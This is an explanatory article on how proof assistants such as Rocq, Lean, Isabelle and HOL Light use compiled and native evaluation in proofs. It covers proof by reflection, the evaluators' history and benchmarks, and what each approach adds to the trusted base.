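# Native evaluation in proof assistants: speed, trust and machine-generated proofs

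## What a proof assistant trusts, and why it would run a program

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows the rules of a fixed logic. Two widely used proof assistants are Rocq, called Coq until 2025, and Lean. Mathematicians use them to check long arguments, and engineers use them to prove properties of software. For example, CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a Rocq proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program does. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what could still go wrong despite that proof, including in the proof assistant itself.

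Many proofs contain long calculations. Writing each step as a logical inference is slow and takes a lot of memory, so Rocq and Lean also let a proof depend on the result of running a program. In the fastest variant, native evaluation, the system compiles the program to machine code, runs it and accepts the result as correct. A bug in the compiler can therefore lead the system to accept a false statement as a theorem.

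### Proofs as expressions

In Rocq and Lean every expression has a type. The number 4 has the type of natural numbers, and a function that tests numbers has the type of functions from numbers to truth values. Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression of that type. *ProofObjects*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, explains that the colon in a program can be read as "is a proof of" as well as "has type". Logicians call the match between the two readings the Curry-Howard correspondence.

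Here is a definition of evenness in Rocq, where `S k` stands for the number after `k`:

```
Inductive Even : nat -> Prop :=
| even_zero : Even 0
| even_step : forall k, Even k -> Even (S (S k)).
```

Evenness can be defined by two rules: 0 is even (`even_zero`), and if k is even then so is k + 2 (`even_step`). The expression `even_step 2 (even_step 0 even_zero)` is therefore a proof that 4 is even. Anyone can check it mechanically by confirming that each piece has the right type.

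Few people write such expressions by hand for a serious theorem. Users instead run tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and assemble the expression. A tactic may be long, complicated and full of bugs. The kernel is the small program that checks the finished expression against the rules of the logic; the Rocq manual describes it as a type checker. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but it cannot by itself produce a false theorem, because the kernel rejects any expression that breaks those rules. People in the field call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn.

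The trusted base is all the software and assumptions that must be correct for an accepted theorem to be valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers writing their own kernel, reproduces Lean developer Mario Carneiro's list of what a Lean user trusts. The user trusts that the logic is sound, including any special handling of numbers and strings in the kernel, and that Lean translated the typed text into the intended formal statement. The user also trusts that a kernel checked the proof and that the hardware and operating system worked. Tactics are not on the list, and neither is Lean's compiler as long as nothing depends on the output of a compiled program.

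An error in the trusted base is worse than an error in an ordinary mathematical paper, where a mistake usually spoils one result and whatever depends on it. In these logics `False` is a statement with no rules for proving it, whereas `Even` has two. If an error in the trusted base lets someone prove `False` anyway, a proof by cases on the possible forms of that proof has no cases to handle. Any statement then follows, including 1 = 2 and every open conjecture and its negation.

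It takes very little to make `False` provable in Rocq. Rocq normally rejects a recursive function unless it can verify that the function terminates. Monniaux and Boulmé switch that check off and define a function that only calls itself. Such a function never returns, so it can have any return type, including `False`, and the "proof" of `False` takes two short commands. In their other example, a programmer means to assume that there is a natural number below 10 but types 0 instead.

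Soundness bugs in the kernel have the same effect, and Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of about one critical bug a year in Coq. They are not very worried about this for CompCert, because its developers would have had to trigger a bug by accident, in a way that looked innocent to readers of the code and survived testing. That does seem very unlikely, but the argument assumes that the developers wanted a true theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that exploit bugs, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

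### Equal by computation

While checking types, the kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are the same, even when they look different. In an example from the Rocq manual, the user has a proof of 2 = 2 and the theorem is 1 + 1 = 2. The kernel replaces `+` with its definition, substitutes the two arguments and chooses the branch that applies to a first argument of 1. Repeating these steps turns the left side into 2. Conversion is the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal by computation alone. Expressions that reduce to the same final form are convertible, and convertible types have the same proofs.

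The test has limits, which Melquiond (2026) illustrates in *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines* with a variable x. A proof of x = x is also a proof of 0 + x = x, because addition is defined by recursion on its first argument, so 0 + x reduces to x. But it is not a proof of 0 + x = x + 0, because the first argument of x + 0 is unknown and the computation gets stuck. The user has to prove that equality by induction.

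The kernel also does not always compute expressions to the end. Melquiond gives the example of comparing `fact 15` with `15 * fact 14`, where `fact` is the factorial. With natural numbers built from 0 and `S`, the value of either side is a string of about 1.3 trillion `S`'s, too many for any kernel to write out. The kernel compares the shapes of the two expressions, unfolds a definition on one side, and compares again until they match.

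Conversion is so useful because the proof doesn't record the steps of the computation. The expression `eq_refl`, which says that a thing equals itself, is enough to prove 1 + 1 = 2, and would also be enough for an equation that takes a billion steps to compute.

### A million is even, twice

The proof that 1,000,000 is even, built directly from the definition, is one `even_zero` inside 500,000 applications of `even_step`. Adam Chlipala's textbook *Certified Programming with Dependent Types* points out, in the chapter *Library Cpdt.Reflection*, that each application also includes the number it starts from as an argument, which Rocq hides when it prints the proof. Written out with no sharing of repeated parts, the proof would contain about 250 billion `S`'s. Sharing can reduce the memory this takes, but the kernel still has to work through the steps.

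A blog post, *computational reflection primer*, gives timings for smaller numbers. For 2048, Coq took 2.92 seconds to build the proof and 2.71 to check it. For 4096, it took 11.98 and 16.01 seconds, roughly four and six times as long. If the growth were no worse than quadratic, a million would take about a week to build and another week to check on the same machine. This is a crude extrapolation, and memory might well run out first.

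Any programmer would rather write a test:

```
Fixpoint evenb (m : nat) : bool :=
  match m with
  | 0 => true
  | 1 => false
  | S (S k) => evenb k
  end.
```

The function takes away 2 until it reaches 0 or 1. By itself its answer is no proof of anything, since `evenb` returns a truth value and `Even` is a statement. The bridge is a theorem that the user proves once, for all numbers:

```
Theorem evenb_sound : forall m, evenb m = true -> Even m.
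```

The proof is by induction in steps of two. For 0, `even_zero` proves the goal. For 1, the assumption is `false = true`, which is absurd, so there is nothing to prove. For k + 2, `evenb (S (S k))` reduces to `evenb k`, so the assumption carries over to k. The induction hypothesis then gives `Even k`, and `even_step` gives `Even (S (S k))`.

After that, the whole proof that a million is even is

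```
evenb_sound 1000000 eq_refl
```

Applying the theorem `evenb_sound` requires a proof of `evenb 1000000 = true`. The proof supplied is `eq_refl`, which proves `true = true`. The kernel accepts it only if the two statements are convertible, which it checks by running `evenb` on 1,000,000, through half a million recursive calls. If the number were 1,000,001, the run would end in `false` and the kernel would reject the proof.

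So half a million steps take place either way. In the long proof, each step is an inference that a tactic has to build and the kernel has to check. The short proof replaces these inferences with iterations of a loop, and its file contains only the name of a theorem, the number and `eq_refl`. For 2048, the *computational reflection primer* reports that this version takes 0.03 seconds to build and 0.07 to check. Nothing is lost in principle, because evaluating `evenb_sound 2048 eq_refl` fully yields the long chain of rule applications again, and Coq confirms that the two proofs are convertible.

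This is proof by reflection, which proves a statement by running a decision program that has been proved correct inside the logic. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of work on formally verified software, describes it as an alternative to tactics for producing proofs. Its uses go beyond claims about large constants, such as the evenness example. To prove that a + b + c + d = a + (b + c) + d for any associative addition, Chlipala first translates both sides into data, small trees in which a, b, c and d are just labels. A program flattens each tree into a list, and he proves once that trees with the same list stand for equal sums. Rocq's standard tactics for algebraic equations, `ring` and `field`, extend the same idea.

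### Who runs the loop

In proof by reflection, nearly all the work is checking whether `evenb 1000000` is convertible with `true`. The shape-matching that worked for the factorials doesn't help here, because one side is just `true` and the other must be fully evaluated. The kernel can do that, but Monniaux and Boulmé note that it is slow because it rewrites an expression rule by rule where a processor would execute a few instructions.

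A compiler is the obvious remedy, and it suits the task fairly well. Melquiond observes that Rocq's rules for evaluating a function call or a case distinction are essentially those of OCaml, the language Rocq is written in. The main difference is that a proof assistant must also handle unknowns such as the x above, which an ordinary program never has to do. Rocq offers bytecode evaluation as `vm_compute` and native evaluation as `native_compute`. Lean's form of native evaluation is `native_decide`.

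| How the system runs `evenb 1000000` | What happens | What this adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel reduction | The kernel rewrites the expression step by step with its own rules | Nothing, beyond any built-in arithmetic that the kernel already uses |
| Bytecode evaluation | A compiler turns the expression into instructions for a virtual machine, which executes them | The bytecode compiler, the virtual machine, and the code that turns the result back into an expression |
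| Native evaluation | A compiler produces machine code, which the processor executes | The translation into a programming language, that language's compiler and its runtime; in Lean, also every replacement annotation that the program uses |

A replacement annotation makes Lean's compiler substitute other code, usually faster, for a function's logical definition. Lean does not require a proof that the two agree. According to the Lean Language Reference, trusting a proof that uses native evaluation therefore means trusting that every such replacement in the libraries is equivalent to the definition it replaces.

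Users do not always know which of these options their proofs use. CompCert's proofs call `vm_compute` directly in a few places and never call `native_compute` directly, but Monniaux and Boulmé add that tactics may call either internally. According to the Rocq manual, an installation with native compilation disabled runs `vm_compute` wherever a proof calls `native_compute`, so the same proof file can have different trusted bases on two machines.

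### Axiom reports and independent checkers

Someone who receives a finished theorem can check what it depends on with an axiom report, which lists the unproved assumptions behind the theorem and every lemma it uses. The command is `#print axioms` in Lean and `Print Assumptions` in Rocq. A normal Lean theorem depends on at most three standard axioms. The report would show an additional axiom if someone had left a gap in a lemma ten files away, or had assumed that a natural number below 0 exists.

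Whether a fast evaluator appears in a proof's axiom report depends on the system. Lean treats the result of native evaluation as an assumption, and the report lists it. An older edition of the Rocq manual prints the report for a small lemma, 1 − 1 = 0 in machine integers, whose proof runs `vm_compute`. The report lists subtraction, the equality test and the axiom that the test is correct, but not `vm_compute`, because Rocq counts the evaluator as part of its checking machinery and the result as ordinary conversion. A Rocq proof can therefore rely heavily on compiled code and still have a clean axiom report. Floating-point arithmetic is an intermediate case. Its operations appear in the report as axioms, and the Rocq manual says that the fast evaluators run them on the processor, assuming that it follows the IEEE 754 standard.

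An axiom report also comes from the system whose work is in doubt. An independent checker is a separate program that rechecks stored proofs, though checkers vary a good deal in how separate they are from the original system. Lean's `lean4checker` replays stored proofs through the same kernel. This catches theorems that were added without a kernel check, but a false proof accepted because of a kernel bug would be accepted again. Rocq's `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`) rechecks compiled libraries and can print their assumptions, according to its Arch Linux manual page.

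A separately written checker offers more assurance. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. It is between 20% and 50% slower than the original C++ kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Another checker, `nanoda`, is written in Rust. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, a false theorem gets past several checkers only if it exploits an error they all share. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means, because no checker can.

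Native evaluation largely removes this protection in Lean. The external tools cannot repeat the computation because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The Lean Language Reference advises anyone who needs that level of checking to avoid native evaluation.

### A correct program and a faulty machine

The correctness proof for `evenb` shows that the function, as defined in the logic, correctly tests for evenness. People sometimes cite this kind of proof to defend native evaluation, but it doesn't show that a machine running `evenb` returns the value the logic assigns to it. That depends on the compiler, the runtime and the processor.

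Suppose the programmer gets `evenb` wrong, so that it returns `true` for 1. Then `evenb_sound` would imply that 1 is even and so could not be proved. The programmer would get stuck on the proof and find the mistake before it could do damage.

Now suppose that `evenb` is correct but a compiler bug makes the machine code return `true` for 1,000,001. The system runs the code, gets `true`, and accepts `evenb_sound 1000001 eq_refl` as a proof that 1,000,001 is even, although `evenb_sound` has no flaw. But kernel reduction of `evenb 1000001` gives `false`. An easy converse theorem shows that `evenb` returns `true` for every even number, so 1,000,001 is not even. Together, the two results prove `False`, from which every proposition follows.

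Monniaux and Boulmé give a working example of such a mismatch from a related practice, translating Rocq functions into OCaml programs. They declare a function in Rocq and bind it to OCaml code that adds 1 to a counter and returns the new count. In the logic, a function called twice with the same input gives the same output, so Rocq proves that the two results are equal. But when the OCaml program compares them, it prints `false`. Here the mismatch affects only the program, because its output is not used in the logic, whereas native evaluation uses a program's output as a step in a proof.

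## Compiled evaluation enters Coq's kernel, from the 1990s to 2011

Proof by reflection came into use in Coq in the 1990s because ordinary tactics were producing enormous proofs. *20.7 History of Ring*, a section of an old Coq reference manual, gives the example of x + 3 + y + yz = x + 3 + y + zy. The proof only swaps y and z in one product, but the expression Coq stores for this step contains a copy of the whole equation with a hole where the product was. A tactic that makes hundreds of such steps stores hundreds of copies. Coq's tactic for algebraic equations worked this way and was too slow, so Samuel Boutin rewrote it using reflection and published the method in 1997. A later version became the `ring` tactic, whose code Coq's *20.6 How does it work?* recommends as a good example of reflection.

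*20.8 Discussion*, in the same Coq manual, expressed some reservations about going further. It noted that some tactics search for a long time, with plenty of backtracking, but leave a short proof, so reflection would gain nothing there. It also conceded that Coq, as a programming language, was "very far from the speed" of OCaml.

### Harrison's objection

The most thorough criticism of reflection came from outside the Coq community. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) discusses HOL, a proof assistant in which every theorem, even one produced by a user's program, must be derived using eight primitive rules of inference. Several researchers had called this hopelessly inefficient and wanted to let verified programs skip the primitive steps. Harrison looked for evidence that these steps were too slow and found almost none.

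One of Harrison's examples is an equation between two long sums with the same n terms in a different order. A program that compares the two sums needs roughly n² comparisons in the worst case, or n log n if it can sort the terms. A HOL program that uses only the primitive rules can match this growth rate but is slower by some constant factor, which he thought would seldom make a feasible proof infeasible.

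Harrison expected larger gains only from more complicated algorithms. Simulating such an algorithm inside the logic would cause a "dramatic slowdown", probably making it slower than the primitive rules. If a system ran a real program instead, its users would need some reason to believe that the program matched its description in the logic. Harrison found that all existing systems translated naively between the logic and the programming language, without a complete formal justification. Robert Boyer and J Moore were the most careful. Their prover, NQTHM, ran compiled Lisp code for simplifiers that it had proved correct. The integers of that Lisp were finite and wrapped around silently, while those of the logic were unbounded, so Boyer and Moore wrote a special addition function that failed on overflow. A system called FOL, at the other extreme, let users attach any program they liked to a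 symbol, including one that computed 1 + 1 as 1.

In *Re: Paper on reflection* (1995), a mailing list reply, Harrison agreed that every system, including HOL, depends on its compiler and hardware. He objected that reflection usually makes the implementation part of the definition of the logic, so that nobody can give a simple account of what the logic is.

Coq needed no extra rule of inference for reflection, because conversion was already part of its logic. This answers part of Harrison's objection, but kernel reduction was more or less the slow simulation he had warned about. Making reflection fast required speeding up the conversion test itself.

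### Running programs with unknowns in them

OCaml already had an efficient virtual machine, but Coq's kernel could not use it unchanged. Ordinary programming languages evaluate the body of a function only when the function is applied to an argument, which is called weak evaluation. They also require every variable to have a value by the time the program uses it. The kernel has to evaluate function bodies while the arguments are still unknown. Otherwise, it could not determine that `fun x => 0 + x` and `fun x => x` are convertible.

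Grégoire and Leroy (2002), in *A Compiled Implementation of Strong Reduction*, solved this with small changes to OCaml's machine and a separate procedure that restarts it whenever it stops too early. Their method evaluates an expression as follows:

1. A compiler translates the expression into bytecode.
2. The machine runs the bytecode until it reaches a function, a piece of data or something stuck on an unknown.
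3. A readback procedure turns this value into an expression again. When it meets a function, it calls the machine on the function's body.

The machine represents an unknown x by a value called an accumulator, written [x]. When the program applies [x] to 5, the machine cannot compute anything, so it records the argument and returns [x 5]. Applying that to 7 gives [x 5 7]. Accumulators also represent other computations that get stuck. If a program has to branch on whether x is zero, the machine stores the whole case distinction in a new accumulator. If a recursive function has to take apart an unknown argument, the machine stores the suspended call.

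Readback has to deal with functions that exist only as compiled code, which it can't inspect. It applies such a function to a fresh unknown and looks at what comes out. Writing V for evaluation by the machine, R for readback and N for the complete procedure, the rules for functions and unknowns are:

```
N(a)            = R(V(a))
R(fun x => b)   = fun y => N((fun x => b) [y])     where y is fresh
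R([x v1 ... vn]) = x R(v1) ... R(vn)
```

The expression `fun f => (fun z => z) f (fun t => 1 + t)`, a slightly more complex version of an example in the paper, contains a useless identity function and an unfinished addition, both inside the body of a function whose argument `f` is unknown.

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine finds a function and stops | the function itself |
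| 2 | Readback applies it to a fresh unknown | `(fun z => z) [u] (fun t => 1 + t)` |
| 3 | The machine applies the identity function to `[u]` | `[u] (fun t => 1 + t)` |
| 4 | The accumulator absorbs its argument | `[u (fun t => 1 + t)]` |
| 5 | Readback reaches the inner function and applies it to another unknown | `1 + [w]` |
| 6 | The machine carries out the addition, which recurses on the known 1 | `S [w]` |
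| 7 | Readback puts the pieces together | `fun u => u (fun w => S w)` |

If the inner function had been `fun t => t + 1`, the machine would have got stuck on `[w] + 1` at step 6. It would then have suspended the call, and readback would have rebuilt the sum.

Grégoire and Leroy give accumulators the same layout in memory as functions, so the machine can call either one without first checking which it has. A check before every call would slow down ordinary programs, which seldom use accumulators. The code part of an accumulator is a single instruction that collects the arguments. Case distinctions don't need a check either, because the machine already jumps to a branch according to a small number, the tag, stored with each piece of data. Accumulators have the tag 0, which leads to an extra branch that suspends the computation. Only recursive functions need an explicit test.

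The conversion test can often compare two expressions without computing their full results. It evaluates each one weakly and compares the resulting values. If both values are functions, it applies them to the same fresh unknown and compares the results. If both are accumulators, it compares their contents piece by piece. It can also stop early when the two values are the same object in memory.

Grégoire wrote a 5,000-line Coq proof that this design is correct, because a faulty evaluator could have made Coq inconsistent. Most of the proof shows that each step of the machine corresponds to zero or more legitimate reductions of the original expression, and that the machine neither gets stuck nor runs forever on an expression that has a value. This gives much more assurance than the naive translations Harrison had complained about. However, the proof covers only a mathematical description of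 the machine, not the code Coq runs, which consists of an interpreter written in C and a compiler and readback procedure written in OCaml. Grégoire and Leroy also mention an open logical question. Their test ignores type annotations, and at the time there was a consistency argument for doing so only in the core of Coq's logic, without inductive types such as the natural numbers.

### The four-colour theorem

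The four-colour theorem was the case that most needed this speed. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in the 1970s with a computer's help. Their argument reduces the problem to a large but finite collection of map fragments, each of which needs a long check. To formalize the theorem in Coq, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner wrote a program for these checks and proved it correct. The kernel then had to run the program on every fragment.

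Grégoire and Leroy used this part of the proof as their main benchmark. They grouped the fragments by perimeter length and timed the checks on a 1 GHz Pentium III with 256 MB of memory. For comparison, they translated the checking program into OCaml and ran it outside Coq.

| Proof | Coq's existing kernel | New evaluator | OCaml bytecode, outside Coq | OCaml machine code, outside Coq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
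| Perimeter 11 | 56.7 s | 1.68 s | 1.18 s | 0.30 s |
| Perimeter 12 | 259 s | 6.50 s | 6.18 s | 1.92 s |
| Perimeter 13 | 680 s | 14.8 s | 15.5 s | 4.11 s |
| Perimeter 14 | out of memory | 69.6 s | 73.1 s | 19.8 s |
| Coq's standard library | 131 s | 135 s | not applicable | not applicable |

The new evaluator was 33 to 45 times faster on the groups that the old kernel could finish, and it also finished the last group. It ran about as fast as OCaml's bytecode, so supporting unknowns slowed it very little. On the standard library it was 3% slower, because most equality tests there are trivial and compiling the expressions takes longer than comparing them.

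Here a constant factor decided whether the proof was feasible, though Harrison had been right that this seldom happens. The old kernel ran out of memory on the largest fragments, and the proof needed every fragment. The OCaml program could finish them in 19.8 seconds, but it ran outside Coq, so Gonthier and Werner would have had to assume its answer as an axiom to use it in a proof.

In the paper's smaller tests, the new evaluator took 14.2 seconds to compute the factorial of 9, against 466 for Coq's lazy interpreter and 61.6 for its call-by-value interpreter, which computes arguments before calling a function. OCaml's bytecode took only 0.347 seconds, largely because it did not need readback, which rebuilds the result as an expression with 362,880 `S`'s. When the test was only to determine whether the factorial was even, the new evaluator took 0.447 seconds and OCaml 0.357. The method works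 best for proof by reflection, which usually ends in `true` or `false` and so needs almost no readback.

### How Coq stores the result

Grégoire and Leroy changed Coq's proof checker so that it called their equality test. This made bytecode evaluation part of conversion, and a user can request it with the tactic `vm_compute`:

```
Lemma fact_six : fact 6 = 720.
Proof. vm_compute. reflexivity. Qed.
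```

The tactic evaluates `fact 6` and replaces the goal with `720 = 720`, which `reflexivity` proves. In simplified form, the proof that Coq stores is

```
eq_refl <: fact 6 = 720
```

The cast `<:` tells the kernel to use the virtual machine to check that the proof on its left has the type on its right. The cast `<<:` selects native evaluation instead, and a plain colon selects the kernel's ordinary reduction.

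At `Qed`, the kernel infers that `eq_refl` proves `720 = 720`. It then runs the virtual machine a second time to check whether this statement is convertible with `fact 6 = 720`. The kernel does not rely on the tactic's result, so if a faulty tactic had put 721 into the goal, the kernel would have computed 720 and rejected the proof. But repeating the computation does not protect against an error in the virtual machine, because both runs use the same machine.

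The stored proof contains only the cast and no axiom, so an axiom report does not show the computation. Another user can recheck the compiled file with `coqchk`, which uses neither fast evaluator and so must check the same equality by ordinary reduction. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the developers' list of serious errors, notes repeatedly that `coqchk` has no virtual machine. Rechecking therefore guards against errors in the virtual machine, but it is least effective for the proofs that depend most on that machine, because ordinary reduction may never finish checking them.

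### Using the ordinary OCaml compiler

The 2002 design required Coq's developers to maintain their own variant of OCaml's virtual machine indefinitely, and bytecode is much slower than machine code. In *Full reduction at full throttle*, Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire (2011) kept the idea of accumulators and the same readback process but dropped the custom virtual machine. Their version of Coq translates expressions into OCaml programs, compiles these with the standard compiler, then loads and runs the machine code.

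The difficulty was to build accumulators in a language that has no such thing. The first solution in the paper labels every value as either a function or an accumulator and checks the label at each call. This works in any functional language but slows everything down. The second solution uses the fact that an accumulator behaves like a function that never stops accepting arguments, which takes only a line of OCaml:

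```
let rec accu atom args = fun v -> accu atom (v :: args)
```

Here `atom` is the unknown and `args` is the list of arguments it has received so far. A call such as `accu atom args 5` returns another accumulator with 5 added to the list. Compiled programs can call accumulators and real functions in the same way, without checking which one they are calling.

Readback still has to distinguish accumulators from real functions. Boespflug and colleagues use a low-level OCaml module to change each accumulator's tag in memory to 0, which no real function has. Readback then recovers the unknown and its arguments from fixed positions in the memory block. In the two programs they tried, this version was 1.5 and 2.5 times faster than the one with labels.

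They also turn each Coq data type into an OCaml data type with one additional case for accumulators. In simplified form, addition becomes:

```
let rec add m n = match m with
  | Accu_nat _ -> (* m is unknown: build a suspended addition *)
  | Construct_nat_0 -> n
  | Construct_nat_1 p -> Construct_nat_1 (add p n)
```

An OCaml programmer would write the last two lines anyway, and the compiler optimizes them like any other code. The first branch runs only when evaluation reaches an unknown.

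The low-level operations bypass OCaml's type checker, which normally prevents a program from treating a number as a function or reading the wrong part of memory. Boespflug and colleagues argue that this is harmless because Coq has already checked the types of the original expression. That is reasonable as long as the evaluator receives only well-typed expressions, but according to the developers' bug list, unsafe tactics can pass it ill-typed ones. The translation also depends on how the OCaml compiler happens to arrange functions in memory.

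### What native code gained

Boespflug and colleagues compared their system with the kernel's standard reduction and the bytecode machine. These are their times on a 64-bit computer with 4 GB of memory:

| Test | Kernel reduction | Bytecode evaluation | Native evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tautology check with binary decision diagrams | 4 min 53 s | 21.98 s | 11.36 s |
| Four-colour theorem, check of the fragments | not tested | 3 h 7 min | 34 min 47 s |
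| Lucas-Lehmer primality test | 10 min 10 s | 29.80 s | 8.47 s |
| 2×2×2 Rubik's cube, solvable in 11 moves | out of memory | 15.62 s | 4.48 s |
| Cooper's algorithm on a formula with 5 variables | not tested | 48.20 s | 9.38 s |
| 2²⁷ trivial recursive calls | 2 min 27 s | 14.32 s | 1.05 s |

In most of these tests native evaluation was two to five times faster than bytecode, about the speedup programmers expect from replacing bytecode with machine code. The recursive calls at the bottom gained the most, nearly a factor of 14, because they allocate no memory and so need little garbage collection. The same program translated into ordinary OCaml and run outside Coq took 76% of the native time, which leaves little room for improvement.

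Boespflug and colleagues report a more than fivefold improvement for the four-colour theorem, which holds on the 64-bit computer. On a 32-bit one, bytecode took 2 hours 24 minutes and native code 46 minutes 34 seconds, a factor of about three. Much of the difference between the two speedups comes from an optimization in the bytecode machine that worked only on 32-bit systems. They also call checking this proof "quite simply unfeasible" without compilation, but they never tested this by running the standard reduction on it, and the failure in 2002 happened on a computer with 256 MB. A patient user with a large modern machine might get further. Still, bytecode already took three hours, and the old kernel was more than 30 times slower on the smaller fragments, so the check would take days at best.

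Binary decision diagrams are a compact way of representing logical formulas. Harrison had cited them as a case where the procedure depends on modifying data in memory, which would make reflection impractical. By 2011, however, Coq could run a verified version in 11 seconds. Machine code sped up this test the least, by less than a factor of two.

With native evaluation, the trusted base includes the whole OCaml compiler. Boespflug and colleagues point out that it already did, because Coq itself is an OCaml program and a compiler error could corrupt the kernel. But native evaluation increases the risk. The compiler translates the kernel once per release, and thousands of users then run the result every day. Native evaluation gives the compiler a new program for each computation, often a strange one that no human wrote, and whoever writes the proof chooses what it contains. A rare compiler error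 is much more likely to turn up there. The translation from Coq to OCaml is also new trusted code, and unlike the 2002 paper, the 2011 paper offers no machine-checked proof of its design. Boespflug and colleagues suggest a verified compiler as one way to reduce what users have to trust.

Native evaluation reached users as `native_compute` in Coq 8.5, according to a blog post from Inria, the French computing research institute. Coq also kept `vm_compute`. Calling a full compiler takes time, so the bytecode machine can easily finish a short computation first.

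### Integers, floats and arrays

Compilation could not help much with arithmetic on unary numbers, which are built from repeated `S`'s. Even the binary numbers in Coq's library are chains of separate digits, so adding two of them takes many steps, while a processor can add two machine integers with one instruction. Boespflug and colleagues reported that their design gave them machine integers and arrays "nearly for free", since the translated programs could use everything OCaml offered. The Rubik's cube test relies on both machine integers and arrays.

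Coq's virtual machine already had a form of machine arithmetic for integers. In the logic, these integers were an ordinary data type with 31 binary digits, and addition was a function on those digits. The bytecode compiler recognized the type and used processor arithmetic instead. Anyone could read the definitions to see what the operations meant, but the kernel's ordinary reduction still had to work through the digits.

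Coq 8.10 introduced primitive integers, which have no such definition. The kernel adds them directly, and axioms specify the results of operations, for example that addition gives the true sum modulo 2⁶³. They have 63 bits rather than 64 because OCaml reserves one bit of each machine word to help the garbage collector distinguish integers from pointers. A user who relies on them trusts the axioms, the processor's arithmetic and the code that connects the two, as well as the software that emulates 63-bit operations on 32-bit computers. Kernel reduction, the virtual machine and native code each implement every operation, and all three must satisfy the axioms, because a user could prove `False` if two of them gave different results for even one sum.

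Coq next gained primitive floating-point numbers. Coq has a formal model of them, in which a number consists of a sign, a whole number and an exponent, with slow but explicit functions for rounding and arithmetic. Axioms state that each primitive operation gives the same result as its counterpart in the model. These axioms add both the model and the processor's floating-point unit to the trusted base. The model has to match the IEEE standard, including its special cases, and the developers' bug list records that one comparison was at first specified incorrectly. For example, the standard has a positive and a negative zero, which compare as equal although dividing 1 by them gives different infinities. An axiom that treated the processor's comparison as logical equality would therefore make the logic inconsistent.

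Primitive arrays are closest to what Harrison had in mind when he wrote that fast algorithms need to modify data in memory. In a logic, changing entry 3 of an array can only mean producing a second array that differs at that position, while the first stays the same. Copying a million entries for each change would be far too slow, so Coq overwrites the entry in place and records the old value, from which it can reconstruct the earlier array if the program uses it again. Users have to trust this bookkeeping as well as the axioms for reading and writing. An error in the bookkeeping could make one array appear to have two different values at the same position.

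The kernel's ordinary reduction also computes with the primitive types, so the code that implements them is in the trusted base of any proof that uses them, even one that avoids `vm_compute` and `native_compute`.

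## How Isabelle, PVS, ACL2 and HOL Light treat computed results

Coq treats results from its fast evaluators as ordinary conversion, so a theorem that depends on them looks like any other. At the opposite extreme, Harrison's HOL Light accepts no result computed outside its rules of inference. Isabelle, PVS and ACL2 run compiled code during proofs, but they differ in what code they allow and what they record afterwards.

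### HOL Light: every sum is a theorem

HOL Light has ten rules of inference and three axioms. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes its kernel as a few hundred lines of OCaml that follow the LCF approach. Whereas Coq's kernel checks finished proofs, HOL Light's kernel defines a data type of theorems and supplies the only functions that can create a value of that type. OCaml's type checker rejects any program that creates a theorem any other way.

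Even for arithmetic, HOL Light has no conversion test that could reduce 7 + 5 to 12 without a proof, so a program that needs this fact must derive it as a theorem by applying rules to the digits. The proof never uses the processor's own addition. The kernel still depends on the OCaml compiler, but a long calculation adds nothing to the trusted base. Two relatives of HOL Light, Candle and HOL4, have since gained fast evaluators, and Candle's is verified.

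### Isabelle: three evaluators and a mark

Isabelle also follows the LCF approach, and its main logic, Isabelle/HOL, is close to HOL Light's. A definition in this logic is a set of equations, which is also how programs look in a functional language such as ML. Haftmann (2025), in *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories*, compares three ways to evaluate an expression with such equations:

- `code_simp` uses Isabelle's ordinary simplifier, which replaces expressions by equal ones and justifies each step through the kernel. It is the slowest and adds nothing to the trusted base.
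- `normalization`, or normalisation by evaluation, compiles the equations but can still handle unknowns and functions, much as Coq's evaluators do. Haftmann calls the amount of code to trust "considerable".
- `eval` translates the equations into ML, compiles the program and runs it. It is the fastest, but the goal cannot contain unknowns.

The result of `eval` enters the logic through an oracle, a function that can create theorems without using the rules of inference. *Writing an Oracle*, from a guide to programming Isabelle, recommends oracles to readers who want a fast decision procedure and "do not care whether it is sound". Isabelle marks every theorem that an oracle creates.

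Isabelle gained `eval` in November 2006. The first version ran the goal as a program and returned a theorem that the goal was equal to `True` or to `False`. By 2011 the developers had restricted it so that the oracle, `holds_by_evaluation` in *code_runtime.ML*, can only confirm a goal. If the program returns anything other than success, the oracle produces the useless theorem that the goal is equal to itself, so a program that stops because a case is missing cannot disprove the goal.

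Isabelle's *added command 'thm_oracles'* (2019) introduced a command that lists these marks. The command covers the lemmas behind a theorem as well as the theorem itself, like an axiom report in Lean. It also lists proofs skipped with `sorry`, because Isabelle treats a skipped proof as an oracle call. A theorem proved by `code_simp` has no such mark, since the kernel carried out every step. Normalisation by evaluation probably leaves one, since its source file, `nbe.ML`, is among those that Isabelle's *simplified oracle interface* (2008) changed.

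The mark shows that generated code settled part of the proof, but gives little indication of how risky that code was. Most of the generated program is based on theorems. In Haftmann's example, the textbook definition of the Fibonacci function calls itself twice and takes exponential time. The user defines a second function that computes two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers at once, proves that the two definitions agree, and tells Isabelle to generate code from the faster one. Lean's replacement annotations allow the same kind of substitution without a proof.

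Isabelle works outside the logic only when it translates the equations into a small intermediate language and prints them as ML. In *Computing huge Fibonacci numbers, by proof and by code*, Paulson (2025) calls this translation "obviously correct" but adds that nobody has verified it and that purists avoid it.

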